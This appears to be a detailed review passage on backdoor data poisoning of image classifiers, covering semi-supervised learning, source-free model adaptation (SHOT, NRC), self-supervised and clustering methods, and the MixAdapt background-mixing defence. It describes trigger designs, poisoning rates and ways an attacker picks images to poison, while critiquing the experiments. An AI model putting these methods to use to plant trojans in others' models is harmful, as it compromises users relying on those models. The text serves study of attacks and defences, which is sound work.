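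The order of events during training also fits the mechanism. FixMatch assigned the attacker's class as the pseudo-label to more and more of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate rose after a delay. Success also tended to be lower for classes that the model classified less accurately. In two CIFAR-10 classes, the model classified only 72% and 65% of clean test images correctly, so fewer of the poisoned images received the label that the attacker needed. Exceptions included two classes with high accuracy where the attack succeeded only about 65% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that the natural features of those two classes are so easy to learn that the model relies little on the trigger.

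The attack worked best when 0.2% to 0.4% of the training data carried the trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that above this range, some poisoned images received arbitrary labels, which tied the trigger to several classes again.

*Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) examines the pseudo-labels more closely. Connor and Emanuele poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images from the attacker's class, 1% of the training set, by adding a trigger pattern to the four corners. Before adding the trigger, they perturbed the images by varying amounts to make the objects harder to recognise. They then compared FixMatch with ordinary supervised training, where the poisoned images keep their correct labels whatever the model predicts.

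| Perturbation of the poisoned images | Success against supervised training | Success against FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 73.7% |
| Moderate (8 of 255 brightness levels) | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Strong (32 of 255) | Higher still | The attack fails |

Making the object harder to recognise forces the model to rely on the trigger in supervised training, but in semi-supervised training it also changes the pseudo-label the image receives. With strong perturbations, most of the poisoned images received confident pseudo-labels from various wrong classes, and the model learned to ignore the trigger.

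A few strongly perturbed images can still help the attacker. The attack improved slightly when Connor and Emanuele combined 475 moderately perturbed images with 25 strongly perturbed ones, but it failed when a quarter of the poisoned images were strongly perturbed. Their explanation is that a trojan first forms on images that already have the right pseudo-label, and that confusing images then strengthen it because the trigger is the clearest thing in them.

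The toy classifier behaves like this too. A mug image with a content value of −0.5 starts with the pseudo-label "stapler" and pushes the trigger weight down. Once other mug images have raised that weight above 0.5, the trigger changes the pseudo-label to "mug" and the same image pushes the weight up. In Connor and Emanuele's experiments, the attack success rate stayed low for many steps and then jumped at about the time nearly all the remaining poisoned images switched to the attacker's class.

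### Choosing which images to poison

Sheng and colleagues applied the same principle to model adaptation and gave the attacker two ways of choosing images. An attacker who has the true labels poisons only the images of the attacker's class, and all of them. This is simple, but the source model may give some of those images the wrong pseudo-label, at least at first, because they differ from the images it was trained on.

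An attacker without true labels relies on the predictions of the source model or CLIP. They take all the images that the model assigns to the attacker's class, then add half as many again (the figure in the 2024 version) from the remaining images, picking those with the highest predicted probability of belonging to that class. On Office, this would raise the poisoning rate from about 3.2% to about 4.8% if the classes were equally common.

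Many of these extra images do not show the attacker's class, but they are close to the boundary. Sheng and colleagues observe that such images tend to move into the attacker's class during adaptation, bringing their triggers with them. This is probably why choosing images by the source model's predictions worked better than choosing by true labels on most tasks in the 2024 version. The attack depends on the label that the user's model will assign, and the source model's output predicts that label better than the true label does.

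CLIP is a less direct guide to the source model's pseudo-labels. It may correctly label a mug that the source model labels a bucket, and poisoning that picture would at first work against the attacker. Such mismatches needn't matter much if the source model gives most of the chosen images the right pseudo-label, because a few confusing ones can help the attack. An attacker who uses CLIP relies on the two models giving the same label to most pictures of one class, which is plausible for everyday objects but less so for specialised images.

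### Triggers that a pretrained network responds to

The semi-supervised attacks targeted networks that were still learning what the classes look like. This gave them an advantage over Sheng and colleagues' attacker, whose target model has already learned the natural features before adaptation begins. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* reports that the trigger and the natural features may compete to be learned early in training, and cites a sharp rise in attack success within the first 5,000 steps.

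Sheng and colleagues give several reasons why this makes a trojan harder to implant. A source model that already classifies well tends to ignore patterns unrelated to the task. A new feature is hard to attach to a class the model has finished learning. Unsupervised tuning also changes the parameters relatively little.

The formula for the toy classifier includes two of these obstacles. If the source model already classifies a triggered mug as a mug with 99% confidence, the factor $1 - c$ is only 0.01 and the image has almost no push. Domain shift helps the attacker by leaving the model with uncertainty for adaptation to reduce. The other obstacle is the trigger feature. The toy classifier has $x_2 = 1$ whenever the trigger is present, but a real network has to detect the trigger with filters that it learned for other purposes. If those filters barely respond, $x_2$ and the push are both close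 to zero.

Starting from a pretrained model may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. Connor and Emanuele also ran their attack on pretrained networks, and moderately perturbed images remained highly effective, although the users in their experiments still had labelled data and trained with FixMatch.

Sheng and colleagues therefore looked for triggers with content that a pretrained network already picks up. They used two:

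- The *blended trigger* is the faint Hello Kitty picture. It has outlines, eyes and a bow, and a network with ImageNet training has plenty of filters for such shapes.
- The *perturbation trigger* is a single faint pattern that the attacker computes on a substitute model, or *surrogate*, so that it moves most images towards the attacker's class. To a person it may look like noise. To the surrogate it resembles the attacker's class, and to the source model it probably does too, if the two have learned similar features.

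In the toy classifier, the blended trigger has a large $x_2$ and a weight that starts near zero. The perturbation trigger starts with a positive weight, which adaptation on poisoned images can then increase. This helps the attacker, but it also makes the trojan harder to distinguish from a universal adversarial perturbation, since the pattern may change some predictions without any poisoning. Sheng and colleagues say the perturbation is less effective on the source model by itself, and attribute this to data augmentation.

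The trigger also has to survive augmentation. If a random crop cuts off a corner patch, the model trains on an ordinary mug and learns nothing about the trigger from that image. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in supervised training, which uses no pseudo-labels. A trigger made of small squares succeeded 83.4% of the time without strong augmentation and 0.0% of the time with it. The success rate of their grid trigger fell from 99.8% to 88.9%, with a much lower poisoning rate. They recommend repeating triggers that cover the whole image, so that any part of it contains enough of the pattern.

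The other results make this look more like a tendency than a rule. Connor and Emanuele's trigger occupied only the corners of the image but worked well against FixMatch, perhaps because a crop seldom removes all four corners and perhaps because they poisoned five times as large a share of the data. Sheng and colleagues describe their perturbation as the same size as the image, but the implementation in the 2025 version confines it to a square of 120×120 or 100×100 pixels. A trigger must be present in most of the altered copies that the model trains on, and covering the whole image is the simplest way to ensure this.

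Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that computed perturbations made poor triggers in semi-supervised learning, where one such attack, Narcissus, had a success rate near zero. The same general kind of trigger works in model adaptation, probably because SHOT and NRC alter images much less than FixMatch and similar semi-supervised methods do, and heavy alteration destroys a finely tuned pattern.

### Training with no classes at all

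Pseudo-labels are the most direct route from an unlabelled image to a trojan, but *self-supervised learning* is another. It trains a feature extractor on unlabelled images before anyone has chosen the classes. In its contrastive form, the network learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar features, and usually to give different images different features. Someone later trains a small classifier on these features with a few labelled images.

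In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues pasted a small coloured square onto half of the Rottweilers in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, about 650 pictures or 0.5% of the total. They trained a network on these images with BYOL, a self-supervised method, and then trained a classifier on clean labelled images. When the square was added to the test images, the classifier mistook 966 pictures of other things for Rottweilers, compared with 32 when the network's training data had not been poisoned.

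Saha and colleagues think the network learns to detect the square because it looks the same in both copies, which makes it an easy way to match them. As the square appears only on Rottweilers, the network comes to treat it as part of what a Rottweiler looks like. They found that the attack fails if the square is visible in only one copy. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the link forms when a crop removes the square from one copy and the network has to match a Rottweiler with the square to one without it. Two older methods that don't compare altered copies, Jigsaw and RotNet, were hardly affected by the attack, but their accuracy was only about 20%.

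Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, offer a short derivation. Assume that the features of a triggered image are a mixture of the features of the clean image $x$ and those of the trigger $r$, so that $f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r)$. Let a plus sign mark the second altered copy. Training increases the similarity of the two copies, which expands to

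$$f(x_*)^{\top}f(x_*^{+}) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top}f(x^{+}) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top}f(r^{+}) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)^{\top}f(r^{+}) + f(r)^{\top}f(x^{+})\right]$$

The first two terms match the object with itself and the trigger with itself, and the last matches the object with the trigger. The network can increase the total without any labels by moving the trigger's features closer to those of the attacker's class. The derivation assumes that features mix in this simple way, which Li and colleagues say is only approximately true of real networks.

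NRC does something similar in model adaptation. If the network responds to the cartoon, two mugs with the same cartoon are more likely to be neighbours, and their agreement then strengthens the predictions for pictures with both a mug and the cartoon.

Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images with an almost invisible repeating pattern that covers the whole picture. Across three contrastive methods, the attack succeeded 62% to 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 20% to 39% of the time on the ImageNet subset. That subset has 100 equally common classes, so 1% of the data amounts to one whole class, and the result is fairly weak for an attacker with that much control. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, attribute the limited success of earlier attacks partly to their reliance on the trigger and object appearing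 together, which they call fragile. Their attack instead lays out the poisoned images to exploit random cropping.

Clustering uses no labels at any stage, even to sort images into groups. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* attacks methods whose training goals are to match the augmented copies of each image and to assign those copies to the same group. A trigger that survives augmentation affects both goals. It draws the features of poisoned images together, and the grouping then strengthens that connection.

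In the experiments, each class had its own small square during training, and each triggered test image carried another class's square. With 10% of the training images poisoned, clustering accuracy on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, was 76.5% for clean images and 10.4% for triggered ones. On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 73.3%. The same squares lowered a clean model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so nearly all of the drop came from what the poisoned model had learned.

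These figures are not attack success rates, because the attack aims to scramble the groups, not to send every image to one chosen class. When the paper poisoned only one of the ten ImageNet classes and put its trigger on images from the others, accuracy fell by less, from 89.3% to 80.5%. The blended picture also lowered accuracy less than the small squares did here, from 88.3% to only 85.6%. The clustering model trained without labels, but the experiments used the true classes to decide which images got which square, so a real attacker would first need some way to sort the images.

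## How often does the attack succeed in experiments?

In the 2025 version of their study, Sheng and colleagues report success rates above 80% for several combinations of trigger, dataset and adaptation method. In the 2024 version, which uses the same datasets and adaptation methods, most of the rates are much lower, and some are close to zero. The attack can clearly work, but its success rate depends heavily on the trigger, and the experiments leave some doubt about how much of the success comes from the poisoned data.

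### Datasets and protocol

Both versions use Office, Office-Home and miniDomainNet, a smaller form of the DomainNet benchmark. miniDomainNet has 40 classes in four domains: clip art, paintings, real photographs and sketches. Each ordered pair of domains is a task, such as adapting a model from clip art to sketches, so miniDomainNet and Office-Home provide 12 tasks each. Office provides four because Sheng and colleagues left out the two tasks with DSLR as the target, since that domain has too few images to poison a single class.

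The procedure is the same for every task:

1. Train a source model, a ResNet-50, on the labelled source images.
2. Set aside 20% of the target images for testing and keep the other 80% for adaptation.
3. Add the trigger to the chosen images among the 80%.
4. Adapt the source model with SHOT or NRC, using the settings in their official code.
5. Measure clean accuracy and the attack success rate on the test images.

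The attacker's class is always class 0, the first on each dataset's list.

An attacker who poisons one whole class of Office-Home adds the trigger to only a few dozen pictures. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced the dataset with around 15,500 images, or about 60 per class in each domain, of which 48 are in the part used for adaptation. The smallest class has 15 images in the art domain and 23 among the real-world photographs.

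### Success rates without a defence

The table gives average attack success rates for models adapted without a defence. In the 2024 column, the attacker chose images using the source model's predictions.

| Trigger and dataset | Adaptation method | 2024 version (%) | 2025 version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended, Office-Home | SHOT | 29.7 | 80.8 |
| Blended, Office-Home | NRC | 29.0 | 86.9 |
| Perturbation, Office | SHOT | 60.3 | 81.6 |
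| Perturbation, Office | NRC | 45.3 | 57.6 |

Poisoning barely changes average clean accuracy in either version. In the 2024 version, the perturbation trigger lowered average accuracy most on miniDomainNet, where SHOT's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 79.2%. Accuracy on single tasks sometimes fell further. When Sheng and colleagues used SHOT to adapt a model from real photographs to sketches, the same trigger lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 68.8%. A user with plenty of labelled test images might notice a drop of that size, but only by comparing the model with one adapted on clean data, and the user has no such model.

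In the 2025 version, the attack succeeded 90.7% of the time when CLIP chose the images to poison. That is higher than any average in the table, so an attacker without true labels or access to the source model seems to be at little disadvantage.

Sheng and colleagues also attacked five network architectures other than ResNet-50. The success rate ranged from 48.4% to 87.9%, so the attack isn't limited to one architecture, though some are much more susceptible than others.

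The experiments also cover the poisoning rate. In the setting used, the attacker's class makes up about 2.5% of the data, so an attacker who alters only that class can poison at most about 2.5% of the data.

### Large differences between tasks

The 2024 version gives results for every task, and they vary far more than the averages suggest. These are the rates for the perturbation trigger on Office-Home, against SHOT, with images chosen by the source model's predictions:

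| Target domain | Lowest of three tasks (%) | Highest of three tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 41.7 | 59.2 |
| Product pictures | 11.2 | 31.7 |
| Real-world photographs | 1.8 | 33.5 |
| Art | 2.1 | 20.1 |

Clip art is also the domain where the unadapted source models were least accurate, at 38.6% to 45.6%. That fits the earlier point that a source model's uncertainty helps the attacker. But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the attack mostly failed on art, where the source models were also not very accurate, at 48.9% to 63.5%.

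Which trigger works better also depends on the task. Against SHOT, the blended trigger succeeded 2.1% of the time when the model was adapted from real photographs to sketches, compared with 34.1% for the perturbation. On Office, the blended trigger did better against SHOT in every one of the four tasks except DSLR to Amazon.

When images were chosen for poisoning by the source model's predictions instead of their true labels, the blended trigger's average success against SHOT on Office rose from 49.3% to 75.9%, and the perturbation's rose from 38.3% to 60.3%. Against NRC, the blended trigger's success fell slightly, from 50.6% to 48.6%. The two selection methods also poison different numbers of images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of which images are poisoned from the effect of how many.

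The attack can also weaken when the attacker relies on the source model's predictions to choose which images get the trigger. In adaptation from clip art to product pictures, this cut the blended trigger's success from 37.6% to 15.1% against SHOT and from 42.1% to 17.7% against NRC. The model trained on clip art probably recognised the attacker's class badly in product pictures, so the attacker put the trigger on many of the wrong objects and left it off some of the right ones.

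### Why the later attack succeeds more often

The models under attack hardly changed between the two versions. On clean Office data, SHOT averaged 85.6% accuracy in the 2024 version and 85.7% in the 2025 version, while NRC averaged 86.5% and 87.0%. The higher success rates therefore almost certainly come from changes to the attack.

The clearest change is to the perturbation trigger, which in 2024 could alter each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. In 2025 the limit is 0.5, inside a square of 120×120 or 100×100 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does in such code, 0.5 is about 128 levels, nearly 13 times the old limit. The square covers about 29% or 20% of a 224×224 image, the usual input size.

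A pattern this strong is no longer faint, since it can turn a mid-grey pixel black or white. The method that computes it also tends to use all the strength it is allowed. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) found in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* that, under a limit of this kind, their generator spreads the pattern out to use the maximum change at each pixel. Their limit was 10 levels, and *AdaptGuard*, by Sheng and colleagues, describes universal perturbations within the same limit as "quasi-imperceptible". Someone looking through a folder of pictures with the 2025 trigger would probably see the same high-contrast square on every picture of one class.

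That matters only if somebody checks the images. A user who adapts a model on unlabelled data wants to avoid going through it by hand, and a few dozen marked images among several thousand are easy to miss. Still, the 2025 results apply to an attacker who relies on nobody checking, while the 2024 results apply to one who tries to go unnoticed even if somebody does.

The blended trigger improved even more, from under 30% to over 80% on Office-Home, but the reason is less clear. In 2024 the Hello Kitty picture had a weight of 20%, which can change a pixel by up to 51 brightness levels, so it was already much more visible than the perturbation. The main text of the 2025 paper doesn't state the weight, so a reader can't tell from it how visible the more successful trigger is. A stronger blend would be the obvious explanation, but a better choice of images could also have contributed, since the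 attacker used CLIP instead of the source model's predictions as a substitute for true labels.

Older triggers failed on most tasks in the 2024 experiments. Besides the BadNets patches, which replaced the four corners of an image with fixed noise, Sheng and colleagues tried SIG, a pattern of horizontal waves, and a blended picture of Jerry Mouse in place of Hello Kitty. The paper shows one favourable task for each:

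| Trigger | Task | Success against SHOT (%) | Hello Kitty on the same task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets corners | Office, DSLR → Amazon | 35.2 | 72.4 |
| SIG waves | Office-Home, art → real-world | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Jerry Mouse | Office-Home, real-world → product | 25.1 | 41.3 |

Even on tasks picked for their good results, none of the three did better than Hello Kitty. The two cartoons gave different results although they were added by the same method, so some pictures evidently make better triggers than others. An attacker who can't see the user's model would have to guess which.

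### How much of the success comes from poisoning?

An attack success rate measures a trojan's effect only if a model without the trojan responds differently to the same trigger. Neither version's tables include that comparison. The 2024 tables give clean accuracy for the unadapted model and for a model adapted on clean data, but show a dash for their attack success rates. This omission is serious for the perturbation trigger because the attacker designs it to change an unpoisoned model's predictions.

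The method of Poursaeed and colleagues makes this plain. A generator network $f_\Theta$ receives a fixed pattern of random noise, $Z$, and turns it into a perturbation, which the method then scales down to fit the limit $\epsilon$:

$$U = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert f_\Theta(Z)\rVert_\infty}\right) f_\Theta(Z)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. The attacker adds $U$ to ordinary images, passes them through a trained classifier, and adjusts the generator to minimise $\log(-\log p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's class. The classifier does not change, but it still assigns many of the altered images to the attacker's class.

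Universal adversarial perturbations can work well without any poisoning. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) cites an average success rate of 52.0% for the method of Poursaeed and colleagues, with perturbations limited to 10 levels, and reports 66.57% for its own method, averaged over ten randomly chosen classes. Success is defined here as in the trojan experiments.

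Sheng and colleagues assume an attacker with a harder job, who computes the pattern on a surrogate rather than on the source model. Such patterns carry over between networks to some extent. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) tested patterns on six architectures and found that one computed for the VGG-19 network changed every other network's predictions on more than 53% of images. But changing a prediction is easier than steering it to a particular class, so this result doesn't establish how many images a surrogate's pattern would send to the attacker's class. Sheng and colleagues say the pattern is less successful against the source model, but give no number.

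*AdaptGuard*, an earlier paper by the same authors, provides the closest thing to a baseline. It computed perturbations from clean source models with the same generator method and limit of 10 levels, then adapted the models on clean target data. The table shows accuracy with and without the perturbation. DomainNet126 is another subset of DomainNet, with 126 classes.

| Dataset | Unadapted, clean (%) | Unadapted, perturbed (%) | After SHOT, clean (%) | After SHOT, perturbed (%) |
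|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 79.1 | 34.2 | 88.8 | 57.6 |
| Office-Home | 59.4 | 22.8 | 71.9 | 40.5 |
| DomainNet126 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 66.8 | 46.3 |

On Office-Home, the perturbation lowered the adapted model's accuracy by 31.4 percentage points even though no target image was poisoned. In the 2024 trojan experiments, the perturbation trigger's success rate against the same method on Office-Home averaged 23.4%. That rate alone is therefore not enough to show that adaptation planted a trojan.

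The comparison probably overstates the problem. The *AdaptGuard* attacker had the source model's parameters and wanted any wrong answer, so the errors could fall in many different classes. The baseline also seems low on some of the 2024 tasks. When the attacker poisoned by true labels, the perturbation succeeded against SHOT only 0.4% of the time on the clip-art-to-art task. The pattern must have been almost useless by itself on that task, unless the poisoning made it less effective. But the attacker computes a new pattern for each task, and another one might transfer better.

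In the 2024 version, Sheng and colleagues measured the perturbation trigger's success after every pass through the data on one Office-Home task, adapting from art to product pictures. It rose gradually with both SHOT and NRC. In the *AdaptGuard* experiments, by contrast, adaptation on clean data made the perturbations less harmful. With SHOT, the loss of accuracy shrank from 44.9 to 31.2 points on Office, and it also shrank on the other two datasets. If the trigger had merely exploited a weakness in the source model, we would expect its success to fall during adaptation. The rise is good, and more direct, evidence that the model was learning the trigger from the poisoned images.

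This evidence comes from a single task, and the first measurement follows one pass through the poisoned data, so the curves don't show the success rate at the start. They also come from the version with the faint perturbation. A pattern with 13 times the permitted strength also hides part of the object, and it may send many more images to the attacker's class before any poisoning. The 2025 figures of 81.6% and 57.6% on Office could therefore include a much larger contribution from the pattern itself, which we can't estimate from the 2024 results.

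The blended trigger is less open to this objection. The Hello Kitty image wasn't designed to resemble class 0, so a clean model has no particular reason to assign pictures containing it to that class. The 2.1% success rate on the task from real photographs to sketches is consistent with this, at least for a 20% blend. A much stronger blend could obscure the object so much that the model defaults to one class, which might or might not be the attacker's target.

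Measuring the trigger's success rate against a model adapted on the same images without the trigger would settle most of this. Saha and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their experiment with Rottweilers. It would take Sheng and colleagues almost no extra work, since they had already adapted models on clean data to measure their accuracy.

### One attacker's class and no error bars

Using class 0 throughout makes the experiments easy to reproduce, but the results for each dataset describe only one class. Class 0 could be unusually easy or hard to attack, since other work has found differences between classes. Shejwalkar and colleagues found them in semi-supervised learning, and they also occur with perturbations on unpoisoned models. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* reports success rates of 74.65% for "hen" and 76.75% for "soccer ball",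 compared with an average of 66.57% for ten random classes.

The tables also give single numbers without showing how much they would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Some of the test sets are small enough for this to matter. The 2024 results for Webcam are consistent with a test set of 159 images, of which about 155 do not belong to the attacker's class. At that size, a success rate near 50% has a margin of about 8 percentage points either way from the choice of test images alone. Training adds further variation because the order of the images and the random crops differ from run to run. Averages over 12 tasks vary less, and a difference as large as that between 29.0% and 86.9% would not disappear if the experiment were repeated. Differences of a few points between triggers or ways of choosing images may be due to chance.

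One result in the 2025 version looks wrong. It concerns one of the other architectures, a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. With clip art as the source, the ViT's clean accuracy under attack is 56.1% without a defence and 81.0% with one. A defence that removes a trojan has no obvious way to raise accuracy on ordinary images by 25 percentage points. If the attack really lowered accuracy that far, it would be easy to notice, which would contradict the results everywhere else. A misprint or a bad training run seems more likely, and repeated runs would have shown which it was.

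## Can mixing image backgrounds break the link between trigger and class?

MixAdapt, the first defence that Sheng and colleagues proposed, spreads the trigger over images of many classes without trying to find it. This makes the trigger a poor predictor of the correct class. MixAdapt appeared in the 2024 version of their study, and in 2025 they replaced it with a method that tries to identify the poisoned images.

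The toy classifier shows why spreading the trigger across classes might work. When all four of its images carried the trigger, their updates to the trigger weight cancelled out. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately add it to the other classes, but mixing images together also mixes in any trigger they contain.

### Mixing images in supervised training

The standard way to mix images comes from *mixup* (2017), which was meant to make networks more accurate by training them on weighted averages of pairs of images, with the labels averaged using the same weights. In *DP-InstaHide* (2021), Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues tested mixup as a defence, along with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image onto another. They put a 4×4-pixel patch on images of the attacker's class in CIFAR-10 and trained networks from scratch.

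| Training | Attack success, 10% of the class poisoned (%) | Attack success, whole class poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6 | 98.3 |
| Mixup | 23.9 | 99.8 |
| CutMix | 7.0 | 14.1 |

Mixup doesn't help when the whole class is poisoned. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) suggest that the network can still associate the class with the patch, because averaging images leaves the patch in the picture. CutMix can cut the patch apart or cover it, which gives the network some examples of the class without it. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) found that a version of CutMix that needs no labels also weakens trojans in self-supervised learning, though it doesn't remove them completely.

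The mixup result may be less discouraging for model adaptation than it looks, even though the attacker there also tends to poison a whole class. Borgnia's networks were trained on no unpatched images of the class, and their clean accuracy was 85.0%, about nine points lower than when only a tenth of the class was poisoned. A source model has already learned what a mug looks like, so it should rely less on the trigger.

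Mixing causes a different problem when there are no labels. In supervised training, an even blend of a mug and a stapler gets a label that is half mug and half stapler. SHOT and NRC have only the model's own prediction for the blend, and that prediction may be wrong or undecided. MixAdapt therefore tries to mix only the parts of each picture that don't identify the object.

### How MixAdapt swaps backgrounds

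MixAdapt changes the images and leaves the adaptation method alone:

1. The source model predicts a class for each target image.
2. A technique called Grad-CAM produces a map of the regions that contributed to that prediction.
3. Inverting the map gives a soft background mask, $m$, which is close to 0 on the important regions and close to 1 elsewhere.
4. MixAdapt blends some of another target image's background into each image, and SHOT or NRC trains on the results.

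Grad-CAM comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of grids, $A^k$, each of which records where in the picture one filter responds. Grad-CAM first works out how much each grid matters for class $c$, then adds the grids together with those weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

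The derivative measures how much the class score $y^c$ would rise if the filter responded more strongly at cell $(i,j)$, and $\alpha_k^c$ is the average of this derivative over all $Z$ cells. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map keeps only evidence for the class. If a filter responds to handles and handles raise the mug score, the map for "mug" will be high around the handle.

The map is coarse. For a ResNet-50 with the usual input size, it has 7×7 cells, each covering 32×32 pixels, so MixAdapt has to stretch it to the size of the image.

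With $m_i$ and $m_j$ as the masks of images $x_i$ and $x_j$, the mixed image is

$$\tilde x_i = (1-\omega m_i)\,x_i + \omega m_j\,x_j$$

where the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The weight $\omega$ sets how much background the images exchange. Sheng and colleagues used 0.3 on Office-Home and miniDomainNet and 0.4 on Office. Here is the calculation for two pixels of a mug picture with $\omega = 0.3$, using brightness levels from 0 to 255:

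| | Pixel on the mug | Pixel in the background |
|---|---|---|
| Mask of the mug picture, $m_i$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mask of the other picture, $m_j$ | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Brightness in the mug picture | 200 | 100 |
| Brightness in the other picture | 100 | 200 |
| Result | 0.97 × 200 + 0.27 × 100 = 221 | 0.73 × 100 + 0.27 × 200 = 127 |

The mug keeps 97% of its pixel and the background keeps 73%. The two weights add up to 1 only where the masks match. In the first column they add up to 1.24, so the pixel comes out brighter than in either picture.

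### The trigger spreads unevenly

At $\omega = 0.3$, a poisoned image keeps at least 70% of its trigger and passes at most 30% to the image it is mixed with. The 2024 attack blended in a Hello Kitty picture at 20% strength, so the trigger remains on the poisoned image at 14% or more and appears on the other image at 6% or less. The trigger therefore reaches other classes, but all the strong copies stay on the attacker's class.

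Suppose that, in the toy classifier, the two mugs carry the trigger and swap backgrounds with the two staplers, with every mask equal to 1. The trigger feature is then 0.7 on the mugs and 0.3 on the staplers. The mugs push the trigger weight up by 0.35 and the staplers push it down by 0.15, for a total of +0.20 instead of the +0.50 without mixing. If the content weight stays at 1, the trigger weight settles at about 1.2, where the pushes balance. At that weight, a full-strength trigger makes the classifier label the doubtful stapler a mug, but not the clear one, which needs a weight above 2. The pushes would cancel from the start only if $\omega = 0.5$.

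Results from semi-supervised learning also point to a partial effect. The blending step in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, used without the method's other two measures, cut the attack success rate from 93.8% to 26.7% on CIFAR-10, but only from 91.8% to 53.8% on CIFAR-100. The paper attributes the smaller drop to CIFAR-100's larger number of classes, which means the trigger appears with the attacker's class far more often than with any other. This blending also had an advantage over MixAdapt because it gave at least half the weight to clean images with true labels.

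### Results against the 2024 attacks

The table gives averages for SHOT when the attacker chose images by the source model's predictions.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, undefended (%) | Attack success with MixAdapt (%) | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, blended | 29.7 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Office-Home, perturbation | 23.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Office, blended | 75.9 | 35.5 | 0.8 |
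| Office, perturbation | 60.3 | 29.6 | 0.8 |
| miniDomainNet, perturbation | 30.0 | 15.7 | 0.6 |

MixAdapt cuts the attack's success rate by at least two thirds on Office-Home and by about half on the other two datasets. The number of classes doesn't explain this difference, since Office-Home has the most. On Office, where the attack was strongest, the blended trigger still works about a third of the time, which is enough for an attacker who can submit several images.

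Some tasks hardly benefit. The perturbation's success rate fell only from 50.2% to 44.6% when SHOT adapted a model from paintings to sketches. When SHOT adapted a model from product pictures to art, the rate fell from 20.1% to 17.6%.

The large drop for the perturbation on Office-Home is suggestive evidence, at best, that much of that attack's success came from poisoning. If the pattern had mostly exploited a weakness already in the source model, changing the training images shouldn't have helped so much. But mixing images can also make a network less sensitive to adversarial patterns in general.

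### What the masks contribute

Sheng and colleagues compared MixAdapt with plain mixup, which blends whole images without masks. The figures are for NRC and match its results under the perturbation trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Dataset | No defence (%) | Plain mixup (%) | MixAdapt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 86.2 / 45.3 | 80.1 / 31.0 | 83.3 / 20.2 |
| Office-Home | 69.7 / 22.3 | 61.7 / 11.3 | 66.8 / 8.3 |
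| miniDomainNet | 80.9 / 23.6 | 78.3 / 9.4 | 80.1 / 10.3 |

The masks mainly preserve accuracy. The unadapted models average 59.1% on Office-Home, and NRC raises this by 10.6 points. Plain mixup loses 8.0 of those points, leaving so little gain that a user might as well skip adaptation. MixAdapt loses 2.9 points, which is still more than a quarter of the gain.

The effect on security is less consistent. Plain mixup did slightly better than MixAdapt on miniDomainNet and much worse on Office. The Office result is odd because, for a given $\omega$, adding a mask never makes a poisoned image lose more of the trigger. Something other than dilution must be involved, perhaps the damage plain mixup does to adaptation as a whole.

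A useful control would mix in backgrounds from unrelated clean pictures. This would weaken the trigger on the mugs without adding it to other images, and show whether spreading the trigger matters or whether any clutter would work as well.

### Choosing the weight, and other triggers

A larger $\omega$ spreads more of the trigger but also disturbs the images more. Sheng and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 0.4 on one Office-Home task, from art to product pictures, with the perturbation trigger. The attack success rate fell steadily to about 2.5%. They expect higher weights to reduce clean accuracy, but it stayed near 78.4% across this range.

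They chose the higher value of $\omega$ for Office partly because Office is easy to attack. A real user wouldn't know whether their own data is easy to attack. With some labels, the user could measure how much a larger $\omega$ reduces accuracy, but without triggered test images they couldn't measure how much it improves security.

Sheng and colleagues also tried MixAdapt against the three older triggers, using the one favourable task for each:

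| Trigger | Undefended (%) | With MixAdapt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets corners | 35.2 | 2.8 |
| Jerry Mouse | 25.1 | 3.3 |
| SIG waves | 27.6 | 14.0 |

The BadNets trigger sits in the corners of the picture, which are nearly always background, so it is close to the ideal case for this defence. The SIG waves also run across the object, and MixAdapt only halved their success. But the Jerry Mouse trigger covers the whole image too and was almost as unsuccessful as the corner trigger, so three tasks aren't enough to conclude that position explains the difference.

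### When the map is wrong

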